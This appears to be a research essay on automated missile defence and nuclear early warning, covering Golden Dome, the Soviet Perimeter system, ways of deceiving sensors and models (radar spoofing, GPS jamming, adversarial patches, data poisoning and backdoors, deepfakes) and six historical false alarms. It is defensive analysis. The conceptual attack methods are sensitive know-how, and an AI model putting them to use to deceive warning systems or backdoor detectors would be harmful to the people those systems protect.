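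A command that made an interceptor turn aside after launch might partly solve this problem. Unlike an intercontinental missile, an interceptor steers until the end of its flight and can receive new tracking data on the way, so a designer could in principle add such a command. It would give people up to 100 or 130 more seconds to correct a mistake. The interceptor would be lost, and neighbouring states would still have seen the launch, but the rocket it was chasing would survive.

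### Golden Dome's sliding scale

Scoles reports that Golden Dome has no public design and that its orbital interceptors are not yet operational. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has said that a limited first stage should be complete by 2028 and the full system by 2035. Defense Daily suggests that the 2028 version may be little more than today's ground-based defences with additions. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that the Space Force also plans to demonstrate an orbital interceptor in 2028.

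Gopalaswamy and Dant quote Guetlein as saying on 14 September 2026 that in peacetime the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop", and that as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". This plan is workable for the slower layers of the shield. For a boost-phase shot, full human approval would require a person to approve the shot within about 30 seconds if the interceptor is heavy. With a lighter interceptor, the defenders would have to give up the shot or approve it before the launch.

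Other officials want more speed. La Nación reports that Major General Mark Piper of NORAD favours an automated network that detects and responds within milliseconds. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests concentrated on command software and the links between sensors and weapons. In August 2025, Defense One (2025) obtained slides from a briefing for contractors that included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". None of these reports establishes which shots, if any, the finished system would be allowed to take by itself.

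The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has requested software that combines radar, satellite, video and intelligence data on missile threats. Its request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires the results to appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. This limit applies only to the display, but it is also easy to misread as a rule about firing.

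Five seconds is a third of the time between detection and the earliest boost-phase shot, so it still affects how much a person can check. DIU wants each alert to carry a confidence score and a record of where its data came from, which would give an operator something to question. It also wants the software to feed other machines directly, and to support workflows in which a person approves each action, supervises and can intervene, or has no role. Whether the five seconds help people check alerts or people are left out will depend on which of these arrangements the military chooses.

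### Perimeter waited for explosions

The Soviet Perimeter system could have led to the worst mistake, mistaken nuclear retaliation, but its designers made it wait for evidence of an attack. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once somebody had turned the system on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. It checked the communications link to the leadership only if it detected an explosion. If that link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a bunker.

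A false report of incoming missiles would not have completed this sequence. A deceiver would have had to both imitate the physical effects of a nuclear explosion and cut the link to Moscow. Even then, the official could have refused. He might have had little time if more warheads were on their way, but the procedure did not require him to act before the first one landed.

The machine could not have distinguished a broken cable from a dead government, and the official could not have called his leaders to find out which it was. He could only have judged whether the other signs of an attack were convincing. Public accounts give little detail about what he could see from the bunker, so outsiders cannot tell how good a check he would have been.

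### Does boost-phase defence break the pattern?

Among systems known to have operated, people have automated most where a single error does the least harm. The warning system run by Israel's civil-defence authority, the Home Front Command, is an even clearer example than the ship gun. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds, without a person checking it first. A false alarm sends people to shelters needlessly, while Perimeter, where an error could have killed millions, left the launch to a person. MonsterMind would have been an exception, at least in the form Snowden described.

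The cost of an error matters in relation to what hesitation would cost. Let p be the probability that an attack is real, L the loss that firing would prevent, and C the cost of firing by mistake. On average, firing does more good than harm if

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L).

If failing to fire at a real attack would do 99 times as much harm as firing at a false alarm, a one per cent chance that the attack is real is enough to justify firing. A ship's gun comes close to this, because holding fire could lose a ship with hundreds of people on board, while firing at a false alarm often wastes only some ammunition. Launching nuclear weapons on a false warning would start a nuclear war, while waiting would mainly put the silo-based missiles at risk, since most of the submarines at sea would survive. A launch on warning is therefore justified only if an attack is close to certain, and Perimeter's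 designers came near that standard by making the system wait for explosions.

Boost-phase defence has a high C and an even higher L, which could be the loss of a city. Under the formula, firing on weak evidence may therefore be justified even though a mistake would be grave. This partly breaks the pattern, because the time limit pushes boost-phase defence towards being as automated as a ship gun, while its errors could involve a nuclear-armed state. However, an interceptor carries no nuclear explosive, and a wrong shot would leave governments time to explain themselves before anybody had to retaliate.

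Guetlein's sliding scale could widen the break. In a crisis, a detected launch is more likely to be an attack, so p rises, which is a fair argument for more automation. But C rises too, because a rival already expecting war may not believe the shot was an accident. An adversary could also time a deception for a crisis. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens once an adversary learns what triggers the change.

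They propose writing the rules in advance and practising them, as Israel's Home Front Command does. This would at least let people argue about the decision while they have time. But the Command has tested its rules against thousands of real launches, and its mistakes do little harm, so it can learn from them. The operators of orbital interceptors would have to rely mostly on simulations and test flights, and a single mistake over China could do too much harm for them to learn by trial and error.

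Which defences act before a person can check also depends on what governments want from automation. Schwartz and Horowitz tested how British members of Parliament and the public respond to nuclear threats. They found some evidence, though it was inconsistent across their experiments, that people take a threat more seriously when a machine would carry it out. They do not recommend such machines, but if the effect is real, a government might automate nuclear launch in the hope that the danger of a terrible mistake would make its rivals more afraid.

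## How can a detection system be made to see an attack that is not there, or miss one that is?

Perimeter's designers made it wait for nuclear explosions, which are very hard to imitate. Most warning and defence systems act on weaker evidence, which an adversary can falsify at five layers: the scene in front of the sensor, the signal the sensor receives, the network that carries the data, the software model that classifies the data, and the reports and images that people see.

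Equipment further along the path often gives no protection against deception. When a radar detects a decoy and a computer passes the detection on, both are working properly, so engineers who checked them for faults would find none.

### Decoys

A decoy is a real object that looks like something else to a sensor. Russia uses cheap inflatable mock-ups of aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems, some of them from China, to draw Ukrainian strikes, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). The United States has the ADM-160, a flying decoy that is released from an aircraft and looks like a full-sized warplane on radar. Wreckage described in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) is the clearest evidence yet of its use against Iran. An air-defence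 crew that fires at a decoy wastes a missile and may reveal where its launcher is.

Iran used dummy missile launchers in the same war. American intelligence analysts could not tell how many of the launchers hit by US and Israeli strikes were real, according to a New York Times report of April 2026, summarised in The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence*. They had far more time than any missile-warning team would have, but extra time exposes a good decoy only if analysts can also get a kind of evidence that the decoy does not imitate.

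### False echoes and false positions

A radar measures distance by timing an echo:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2.

If a transmitter sends back a copy of a radar's pulse ten microseconds late, the radar shows a nonexistent object 1.5 km behind the transmitter. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) surveys such attacks on short-range radars like those in self-driving cars. Many of them work only if the attacker knows the radar's internal settings or can synchronise with it. But one system, MadRadar, estimates an unknown radar's settings in real time, and can then add false objects, remove real ones or move them. Missile-warning radars are far more powerful and work over thousands of kilometres, so success against a car's radar is weak evidence that anyone could fool a missile-warning radar in the same way.

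The shape of a false track affects how soon somebody becomes suspicious. *SpoofTrackBench* (2025) simulates several kinds by adding false detections to radar data on aircraft. A "ghost" corresponds to no object at all, while a drifting track starts at a real object's position and gradually leaves it:

false position at time t = true position + αt in a fixed direction,

where α is the speed of the drift. At 5 metres per second, the error is 5 metres after one second and 600 metres after two minutes. A ghost appears suddenly, which may catch an operator's eye. With drift there is no sudden jump to notice, so it can use up more of the correction window.

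Satellite navigation is easier to attack because its signals are very weak when they reach the ground. On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region. Some ships' instruments placed them at airports or at a nuclear power plant (Hunt, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, 2026). Armed forces use such interference mainly to throw drones and missiles off course, and the merchant ships were not the intended targets. An expert told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming was still affecting 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June (The National, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, 2026).

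People can often correct such errors quickly if they have another way to navigate. If a navigation system shows a ship at an airport while it is at sea, the captain knows the position is wrong. When interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio in Finland, the crew climbed, approached from another direction and still landed on time (Katola, 2026, *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*).

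Finding out who sent the signal is harder. After interference over Stockholm in November 2026, a Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia, while an analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic that had switched off its tracker, and both could be right. In the Gulf, The Indian Express' *Why GPS jamming around the Strait of Hormuz* reported suspicion of Iran in March but no official confirmation. A government deciding whether to retaliate would need to know who was responsible, even though the Finnair crew could land safely without knowing.

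### False data in the network

A false reading can spread to people whose own equipment nobody has attacked. To avoid collisions, ships broadcast the positions they get from satellite navigation. If a spoofer feeds one ship's receiver a false signal, the ship broadcasts the false position to nearby vessels, coastal authorities and commercial tracking services. Kassas (2026), in *From Hormuz to the cockpit*, describes the resulting fleets of "ghost ships", which look real to everyone else on the network.

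An intruder might also change data directly, which avoids having to deceive a sensor by imitating a physical object but requires getting into the network first. Isolating a network from the internet helps but does not make it safe. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) cite Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that had reached Iran's isolated uranium centrifuges. They also cite the SolarWinds attack of 2020 as evidence that intruders can enter through contractors, and suggest that even operators of nuclear command systems should assume an intruder has already got in.

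Stuxnet also masked its attack by replaying earlier, normal readings to the plant's operators while it interfered with the centrifuges, so the operators had little reason to step in. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant to do this. An intruder in a warning network would need similar knowledge to write false missile tracks that had the right format and agreed with one another.

### Adversarial examples

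Much of the recent research concerns software that learns to recognise objects from examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make such software misclassify it. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (2024) describes how researchers at MIT got an image classifier to label machine guns as helicopters.

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and let f(x) be the label the model gives it. The attacker looks for a change d such that

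size of d ≤ e and f(x + d) ≠ f(x).

The limit e keeps the change small. A common measure of its size is the largest change to any single pixel. If e is one per cent of the brightness range, a person would probably see no difference between the two images.

A simple model illustrates how such a small change can alter the label. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports "missile" if the total is above zero. The attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens all the others by the same amount. The total rises by

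10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, a hundredth as much as the deliberate change. The attack would make the model classify an image with a total of −0.5 as a "missile", while ordinary sensor noise would almost never do so. A model can therefore pass every test against natural noise and still be easy to deceive. Real neural networks are more complicated, but small changes can build up in them in much the same way.

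In the physical world, an attacker can rarely adjust every pixel of an image. Attackers usually use a patch instead, which can change the pixels it covers a great deal but is limited in area. The patch's pattern also has to work from different angles and in different light.

In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has a copy of the model and can calculate the most harmful change to its input. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model. They can submit many inputs and study the answers, or they can build a substitute model, design the attack against that, and hope it also works on the real one.

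An attack designed to fool one model can also fool another, because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to depend on similar features, including unreliable ones. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) found that a model for recognising targets in radar images relied more on the background than on the target. If two models share that weakness, the same change to the background can mislead both.

### What attacks have achieved in the laboratory

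Three recent experiments tested attacks on infrared, visible-light and radar images. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried to hide people from an infrared camera. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tried to hide cars from a camera overhead. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) tried to make software misidentify military vehicles in images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image as the radar moves past the target.

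| Study | Method | What the attacker had | Physical or digital | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Cold patches on clothing, 4.8 to 8.4 metres from the camera | The model's answers, but not its workings | Physical | The detector missed 93% of people it would otherwise have found |
| Woo and Lee | Printed patches on or around three cars, filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up | The whole model | Physical | The detector's confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of normal |
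| Lemeire and colleagues | Four metal reflectors on or near each vehicle | The whole model, but not the radar's viewing angle | Simulated | The model misidentified 69% of the images it had previously got right |

The infrared result is the most striking but also the furthest from missile warning in scale. The attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent at distances up to 6 metres to 85 per cent at 8.4 metres, as people became smaller in the image. Hu and colleagues also designed and tested the patches on the same detector. When they applied the pattern to eight other detectors in digital images, its success rate ranged from 14 to 63 per cent. The most resistant detector was a transformer, a design that relates distant parts of an image to one another. The pattern worked better on older designs that build up from local detail.

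Woo and Lee found that a test on digital images can misidentify which attack works better outdoors. In digital images, patches on the ground around a car reduced the detector's confidence by 86 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for a patch on the roof. Outdoors, the roof patch usually worked better, probably because it moved with the car, while small placement errors spoiled the pattern on the ground. They credit their table of outdoor results to a 2022 paper, so those measurements are probably older than the publication date suggests. They report how far the detector's confidence fell, but not how often it missed a car outdoors.

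In the radar study, the reflectors' positions mattered much more than their presence. Lemeire and colleagues had a success rate of only 7 per cent with four randomly placed reflectors, and 82 per cent with eight in calculated positions. An attack designed on one model also fooled another 77 per cent of the time, more often than it fooled the first. But all the models were trained on the same images, and a real attacker might not have the defender's training data.

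Nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this type on a radar-image system, according to Lemeire and colleagues. Zhang, Qin and Wang designed another attack to resemble electronic jamming, but claim only a "strong potential for physical realization" (*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, 2026).

Defences can reduce these success rates. Hu and colleagues retrained a detector on images that contained their own attack, and in digital tests the attack's success rate fell from 86 to 28 per cent. It rose to 37 per cent after they redesigned the pattern against the retrained detector. Software designed to remove the patches from the image left the attack with a 66 per cent success rate. Woo and Lee suggested searching vehicles for unusual patterns and comparing successive video frames, but did not test either idea.

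In all three experiments the attacker hid or mislabelled something that was really there. Causing a false alarm is a stricter task, because any wrong label will do for hiding a missile, while a false alarm requires a particular one:

f(x + d) = "missile".

The results are therefore better evidence for masking than for faking an attack.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means corrupting the examples a model learns from. In one version, the attacker plants a backdoor, and the model works normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) warns that satellite systems that keep learning in service are open to both poisoning and backdoors. It reports no publicly confirmed satellite incident traced to an attack on machine learning.

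Training examples are especially scarce for missile warning. *Introduction: Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which opens a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, notes that very few real events involve nuclear weapons. Developers may therefore have to create training data from simulations and war games. The essay adds that armed forces have an incentive to corrupt the data their rivals collect.

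Examples of attacks are scarcer than examples of launches, since satellites can watch hundreds of rockets a year. But a model would learn to recognise Russian and Chinese missiles partly from Russian and Chinese tests, so the most likely adversaries would supply some of its training data. In principle, a state could fly misleading tests, but each would use up a missile, and the state would not find out whether the tests had misled the model. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this.

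### False reports and images

A false message can also deceive people when the channel carrying it works perfectly. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025, knowing that Russian forces were listening. Analysing the signal would not have exposed the deception, because only the words were false.

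AI has made false images much easier to produce. During the Iran war, the state-run Tehran Times published an AI-generated picture of a destroyed American radar in Qatar, according to The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026). Popular videos of Iranian inflatable tanks were also AI fakes, although such decoys do exist. Another AI image showed damage to a US naval base in Bahrain, and an analyst at the defence intelligence company Janes said it turned out to match what had happened almost exactly. Showing that an image is fake therefore does not rule out the event it depicts.

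A general suspicion of fakes can help an attacker. Wehsener and colleagues describe a "liar's dividend", in which poisoned data lead to paralysis or accidental escalation. Officials who know that some of their information is false may hesitate over a genuine warning, which would let an attacker mask an attack without hiding it from sensors.

Deepfakes, realistic AI-made images, videos or voices, could reach officials through their private phones and email. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, warn that AI can tailor such messages to the people responsible for nuclear weapons, and that often only the target would see them. Like Shanahan, they doubt that a human in the loop is enough protection against bad information. Their report collects the views of 32 experts and does not claim that they agree, so it is better evidence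 of what specialists fear than of how likely those dangers are.

A deepfake alone probably wouldn't start a formal nuclear warning, because that process begins with sensors. But it could make a false alarm more convincing. For example, a forged video of a rival leader announcing war would make a president more likely to believe that an attack is real. During a real attack, a forged reassurance could make the president less likely to believe the warning.

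### How much of this applies to missile warning?

To fool a satellite into detecting a false missile, someone would have to reproduce a booster's heat and motion. The first stage of a large solid-fuel missile burns several hundred kilograms of propellant a second and releases more than a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station. A fire on the ground might be bright enough, but it would not climb and accelerate to several kilometres per second. The most practical way to imitate a large rocket is to launch another one, which makes each false missile expensive, and the satellites would also see where it came from.

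The patterns in the laboratory experiments would be of little use against many warning satellites, which orbit about 36,000 km up. From there, a booster is probably little more than a moving point of light, with no visible surface to carry a pattern. The attacker could change only a few things, such as the booster's brightness and path. In the simple model above, the advantage of a deliberate change over random noise was √n, where n is the number of values the attacker can alter. With 10,000 pixels the advantage was 100, but with 100 measurements it would be 10.

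The attacker would usually also lack access to the model. Hu and colleagues did not need to see inside their detector, but they could test hundreds of patterns on it and see the results, which no outsider could do with NORAD's software. A state with its own infrared satellites could train a substitute detector on its own records of launches. It is uncertain whether an attack that fooled the substitute would also fool the real system, because success rates varied widely even between detectors trained on the same data.

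The attacker also could not rehearse a false attack under real conditions. The outdoor tests of car patches suggest how much rehearsal matters, because an attacker who relied on the computer results would have chosen the weaker layout. A warning system also observes a booster many times during its ascent, so the false signal would have to stay convincing for minutes as the supposed missile moved. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, studied attacks on a classifier that sees the same place more than once, but they tested them only on a computer.

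These obstacles protect the scene, the signal and the model much better than they protect the network. An intruder who could write false tracks into the data would not need a rocket or a pattern. The main difficulty would be getting access, and public sources don't show how hard that would be. Deceiving a leader through a private message would require even less technical skill, but the leader would also have the sensor reports to weigh against it.

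### Is it easier to fake an attack or to hide one?

Someone faking an attack on missile silos would have to create many false missiles, because one or two real ones could not destroy the silos. In Blair's timetable, the deception would have to survive about 17 minutes of checking, with radars looking for warheads during the last part. But if analysts reject three of 50 false tracks, the other 47 may still look like an attack, although the three rejections would give people a reason to doubt the rest.

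Hiding a large attack allows no failures, because one detected missile can reveal it. Suppose each missile had a 93 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the success rate of the cold patches at a few metres. If the chances were independent, the probability that all 50 missiles would escape notice is

0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 0.03.

For two missiles it is 0.86. A small attack is therefore much easier to hide than a large one, unless perhaps an intruder could suppress all the tracks in the network at once.

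An attacker can practise disguising a weapon as a satellite during any ordinary space launch, and the disguise can work even if the weapon is detected. Faking a large attack can't be practised as safely, because a failed attempt could put the victim on alert and expose the method. For an attacker without access to the network, hiding a few weapons is therefore probably easier than faking many. With access, faking them could be easier. Stuxnet's makers had to hide real damage from operators who might have noticed it in other ways, while a false track only has to last until somebody acts on it.

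## How were the known nuclear false alarms caught, and how quickly?

People caught all six of the best-known nuclear false alarms before anyone launched a weapon. All six were accidents, with causes as different as the rising Moon and a 46-cent computer chip.

| Alarm | Source of error | What exposed it | Minutes to correction | How far the response had gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Radar echoes from the Moon | Uncertain | Unknown, but "quickly" | Report of an attack |
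| November 1979 | Test data on live displays | Satellites and radars detected nothing | 6 to 8 | Fighters and the president's command aircraft took off |
| 3 June 1980 | Failed chip in message equipment | Sensors detected nothing, and the numbers made no sense | 3 to NORAD's all-clear, 32 to the end of the conference | Bomber crews started engines, and a command aircraft took off |
| September 1983 | Satellite software misread a signal in difficult light | No launch in the satellite's picture, and too few missiles | Unknown | Alarm reached the Soviet General Staff |
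| January 1995 | Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket | Probably the rocket's path | Unknown | Alarm reached Moscow; the president's part is disputed |
| January 2018 | Hawaii official sent a real alert during a drill | A check with the military | About 3 to find the error, 38 to correct it on phones | The public took shelter |

### Moon echoes, October 1960

In October 1960, an American warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, and the system reported a missile attack. A radar pulse takes

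2 × 384,000 km ÷ 300,000 km per second ≈ 2.6 seconds

to reach the Moon and come back. By then the radar has sent out more pulses, so its computer can mistake the echo for the reply to a recent one and place the object only a few thousand kilometres away. The National Security Archive reports that people quickly understood the mistake, but gives no times. Popular accounts add that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York, which made an attack on North America hard to believe.

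### A simulated attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a simulated Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles. Engineers were testing new warning software, according to the National Security Archive and the U.S. Space Force, and the test data got into the live display in a way that NORAD could never reproduce. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) repeats the popular account that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion.

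The simulation was realistic enough that staff could not immediately recognise it as false. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described what happened next in a memorandum to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed things that did not fit a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that officials had concluded in less than six minutes that the alarm was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment. In Blair's timetable, staff would still have been connecting the president's advisers at that point.

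The alarm sent ten fighters into the air, along with the president's emergency command aircraft, which left without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on alert, but Wright writes that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews raised their readiness. Brown wrote within two weeks of the alarm and presumably had the military's reports, so his account is probably more reliable, though he also had a reason to reassure the president.

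NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. Brown told Carter that a new rule against connecting the test computer without warning had removed any chance of a repeat. By March 1980, however, Pentagon officials were again trying to stop test data from going out as real data, according to a memorandum in the National Security Archive's collection.

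### A failed chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command centres to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In 1980 a failing chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the events of 3 June 1980 from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. in Washington, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. At 2:27 SAC ordered crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. A minute later NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and by about 2:29 the crews had orders to shut down the engines but stay on board.

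The false counts continued, with SAC's display showing 2,020 intercontinental missiles at 2:31 and the Pentagon's showing 200 submarine missiles at 2:37. Soon afterwards a display showed 220 intercontinental missiles as already landed. NORAD judged the data false at 2:40, but at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer still called a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Pacific commander's emergency aircraft took off at 2:51, and the conference ended at 2:57.

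NORAD correctly judged the alarm false after three minutes, but people took another 29 minutes to close it. In Blair's timetable, the first silo-based missile launches 21 minutes after detection. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the delay did not bring anyone close to a launch, because all the command centres already believed the data were wrong. They write that the duty officer called the conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this explanation far too generous. He sees no good reason to call a more senior conference about an alarm that NORAD had already rejected.

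Hart and Goldwater list three clues that revealed the error. The sensors had detected no missiles, the reports did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command centres were receiving different numbers. NORAD's talking points, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), also mention the sudden jumps to totals such as 200 and 2,020.

On 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, the false missiles appeared again. SAC sent its crews back to their aircraft, even though everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. NORAD formally rejected the alarm in under four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. Afterwards, SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors before alerting crews.

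### The night call to Brzezinski

Popular accounts often mix up the two American alarms. Robert Gates, a former White House staff member, recorded Brzezinski's story that his military assistant, William Odom, called him at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Odom then called back to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had not detected any launches.

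The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this call to 9 November 1979, and UPI (2019) puts the simulated attack at 3 a.m. that day. Podvig traces the story to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour and the numbers better. That alarm began at 2:25 a.m., and SAC's display showed 200 missiles and then 2,020. Odom wrote on 3 June that he had monitored the conference call the night before. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits only the November alarm, so he or Brzezinski may have merged two memories. If the rest of the story is right, on one of these dates a false warning came within a minute of reaching the president.

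### Petrov's decision, September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that a satellite had detected an American missile launch. A few minutes later it reported several launches and raised the warning to "missile attack". The duty officer at the satellite command centre, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real.

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But they could look at the picture from the satellite's sensor, and it did not confirm a launch. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely and that the United States would not begin one with so few missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. He reported the alarm as false, and a commission later concluded that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting.

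Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the usual account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger. The alarm apparently went automatically to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly. He finds no evidence that anyone there considered acting on it, and thinks they would probably have recognised the error without Petrov.

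Even if they had believed the alarm, Soviet procedure required several more steps:

1. The General Staff would connect the political and military leaders in a conference.
2. If the leaders agreed, they would send a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order.
3. They would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. Only after that would they decide whether to order a launch.

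A false alarm produces no explosions, so on this account the worst likely result was a mistaken preliminary command.

Blair, by contrast, described the Russian system as set up to launch on warning. Podvig accepts that the Soviet Union could technically have done this, but argues that its leaders had little reason to. Their radars stood on Soviet territory and detected missiles late, which left very little time to decide. They also expected enough of their weapons to survive an attack that they could retaliate afterwards.

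His argument about the procedure is persuasive, but it rests largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and it cannot establish what frightened leaders would have done in autumn 1983. A mistaken preliminary command would also have carried a risk, because it would have authorised a reserve command post to launch under Perimeter's conditions. Petrov was probably not the only safeguard against a computer error starting a war, but he helped to stop the alarm before anyone gave that command.

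Podvig is less reassuring about Russia today. Russia's 2020 doctrine allows a nuclear response to "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack, without requiring an explosion first. He suspects that the old procedure remains largely in place and that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. But he warns that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

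### A research rocket, January 1995

In the Norwegian case, the radar detected a real rocket. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the site and climbed to about 1,500 km, within view of the Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk. Norway had announced the launch, but Podvig thinks the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

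The alarm apparently reached a command centre in Moscow. The news agency Interfax then reported that Russian defences had shot the rocket down, but withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no missile defence in the region. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear command terminal during the incident. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) repeats this claim without question. Podvig doubts it, because no disinterested source with knowledge of the events has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the incident. It is unclear what ended the alarm. Further tracking would have shown that the rocket was heading towards the North Pole, away from Russia.

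### Hawaii, January 2018

On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a real alert during a drill, telling people across the state to take shelter from an incoming missile. No sensor had reported one. The Federal Communications Commission found that officials had checked with the military and knew within about three minutes that there was no missile. But the agency had no correction ready to send, and phones did not receive one until 38 minutes after the alert.

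The alert did not put any nuclear forces in motion, so it provides little evidence about the danger of a launch. But it does let us examine the terms of the correction test introduced earlier separately. People noticed and checked the error almost at once, and nearly all the delay came from getting the correction out.

### Which clues could a deceiver remove?

Implausible numbers would be the easiest clue for a deceiver to remove. A deceiver would not show 200 missiles on one command centre's screens and none on another's, or report that missiles had already landed where nothing had exploded. The false attack would also be large enough to convince an officer who, like Petrov, expected a real first strike to involve many missiles.

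Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. An officer who assumes this will correctly reject many false alarms, but might also reject a real warning of a small attack on the leadership, like the one Wright and Fetter describe.

Checks against other sensors are harder to defeat. The November 1979 alarm is the closest of the six to a deliberate deception, because engineers had designed the false attack to look real, and at first it did. Officers still found the discrepancy within a minute by checking data directly from the satellites and radars. The June 1980 error also entered the system downstream of the sensors. An intruder would therefore need to falsify the direct feeds as well as NORAD's output to avoid the risk of being caught in the same way.

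The direct feeds can be wrong too. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the American west coast reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described listening to the conference call and wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer did not bring in Brzezinski or Brown, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. According to Hart and Goldwater, the radar had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit.

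According to Podvig, Soviet procedure required waiting for the predicted impact. Waiting would expose any purely electronic attack, because no warheads would land, but a state that plans to launch on warning gives up that check.

A calm political setting can also make people doubt an alarm, as Wright believes it did in November 1979. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that officials might have been jumpier during a confrontation, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. But people still caught the false alarms of June 1980, which came after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Petrov's, which came during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. Someone trying to fool the system could not easily create a crisis, but could wait for one, or for a day when real test launches were due.

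Distrust of the equipment also helped. Podvig writes that Soviet operators knew their systems were unreliable and interpreted strange signals with that in mind. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction caused an order to go on alert to be sent to about thirty missile command centres, and only one did. More reliable equipment would probably make operators slower to suspect a deception.

An intruder might exploit the same distrust by causing several false alarms on purpose, so that operators dismiss a real one. This is the "liar's dividend" described earlier. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion in the command centres after the June alarm and asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

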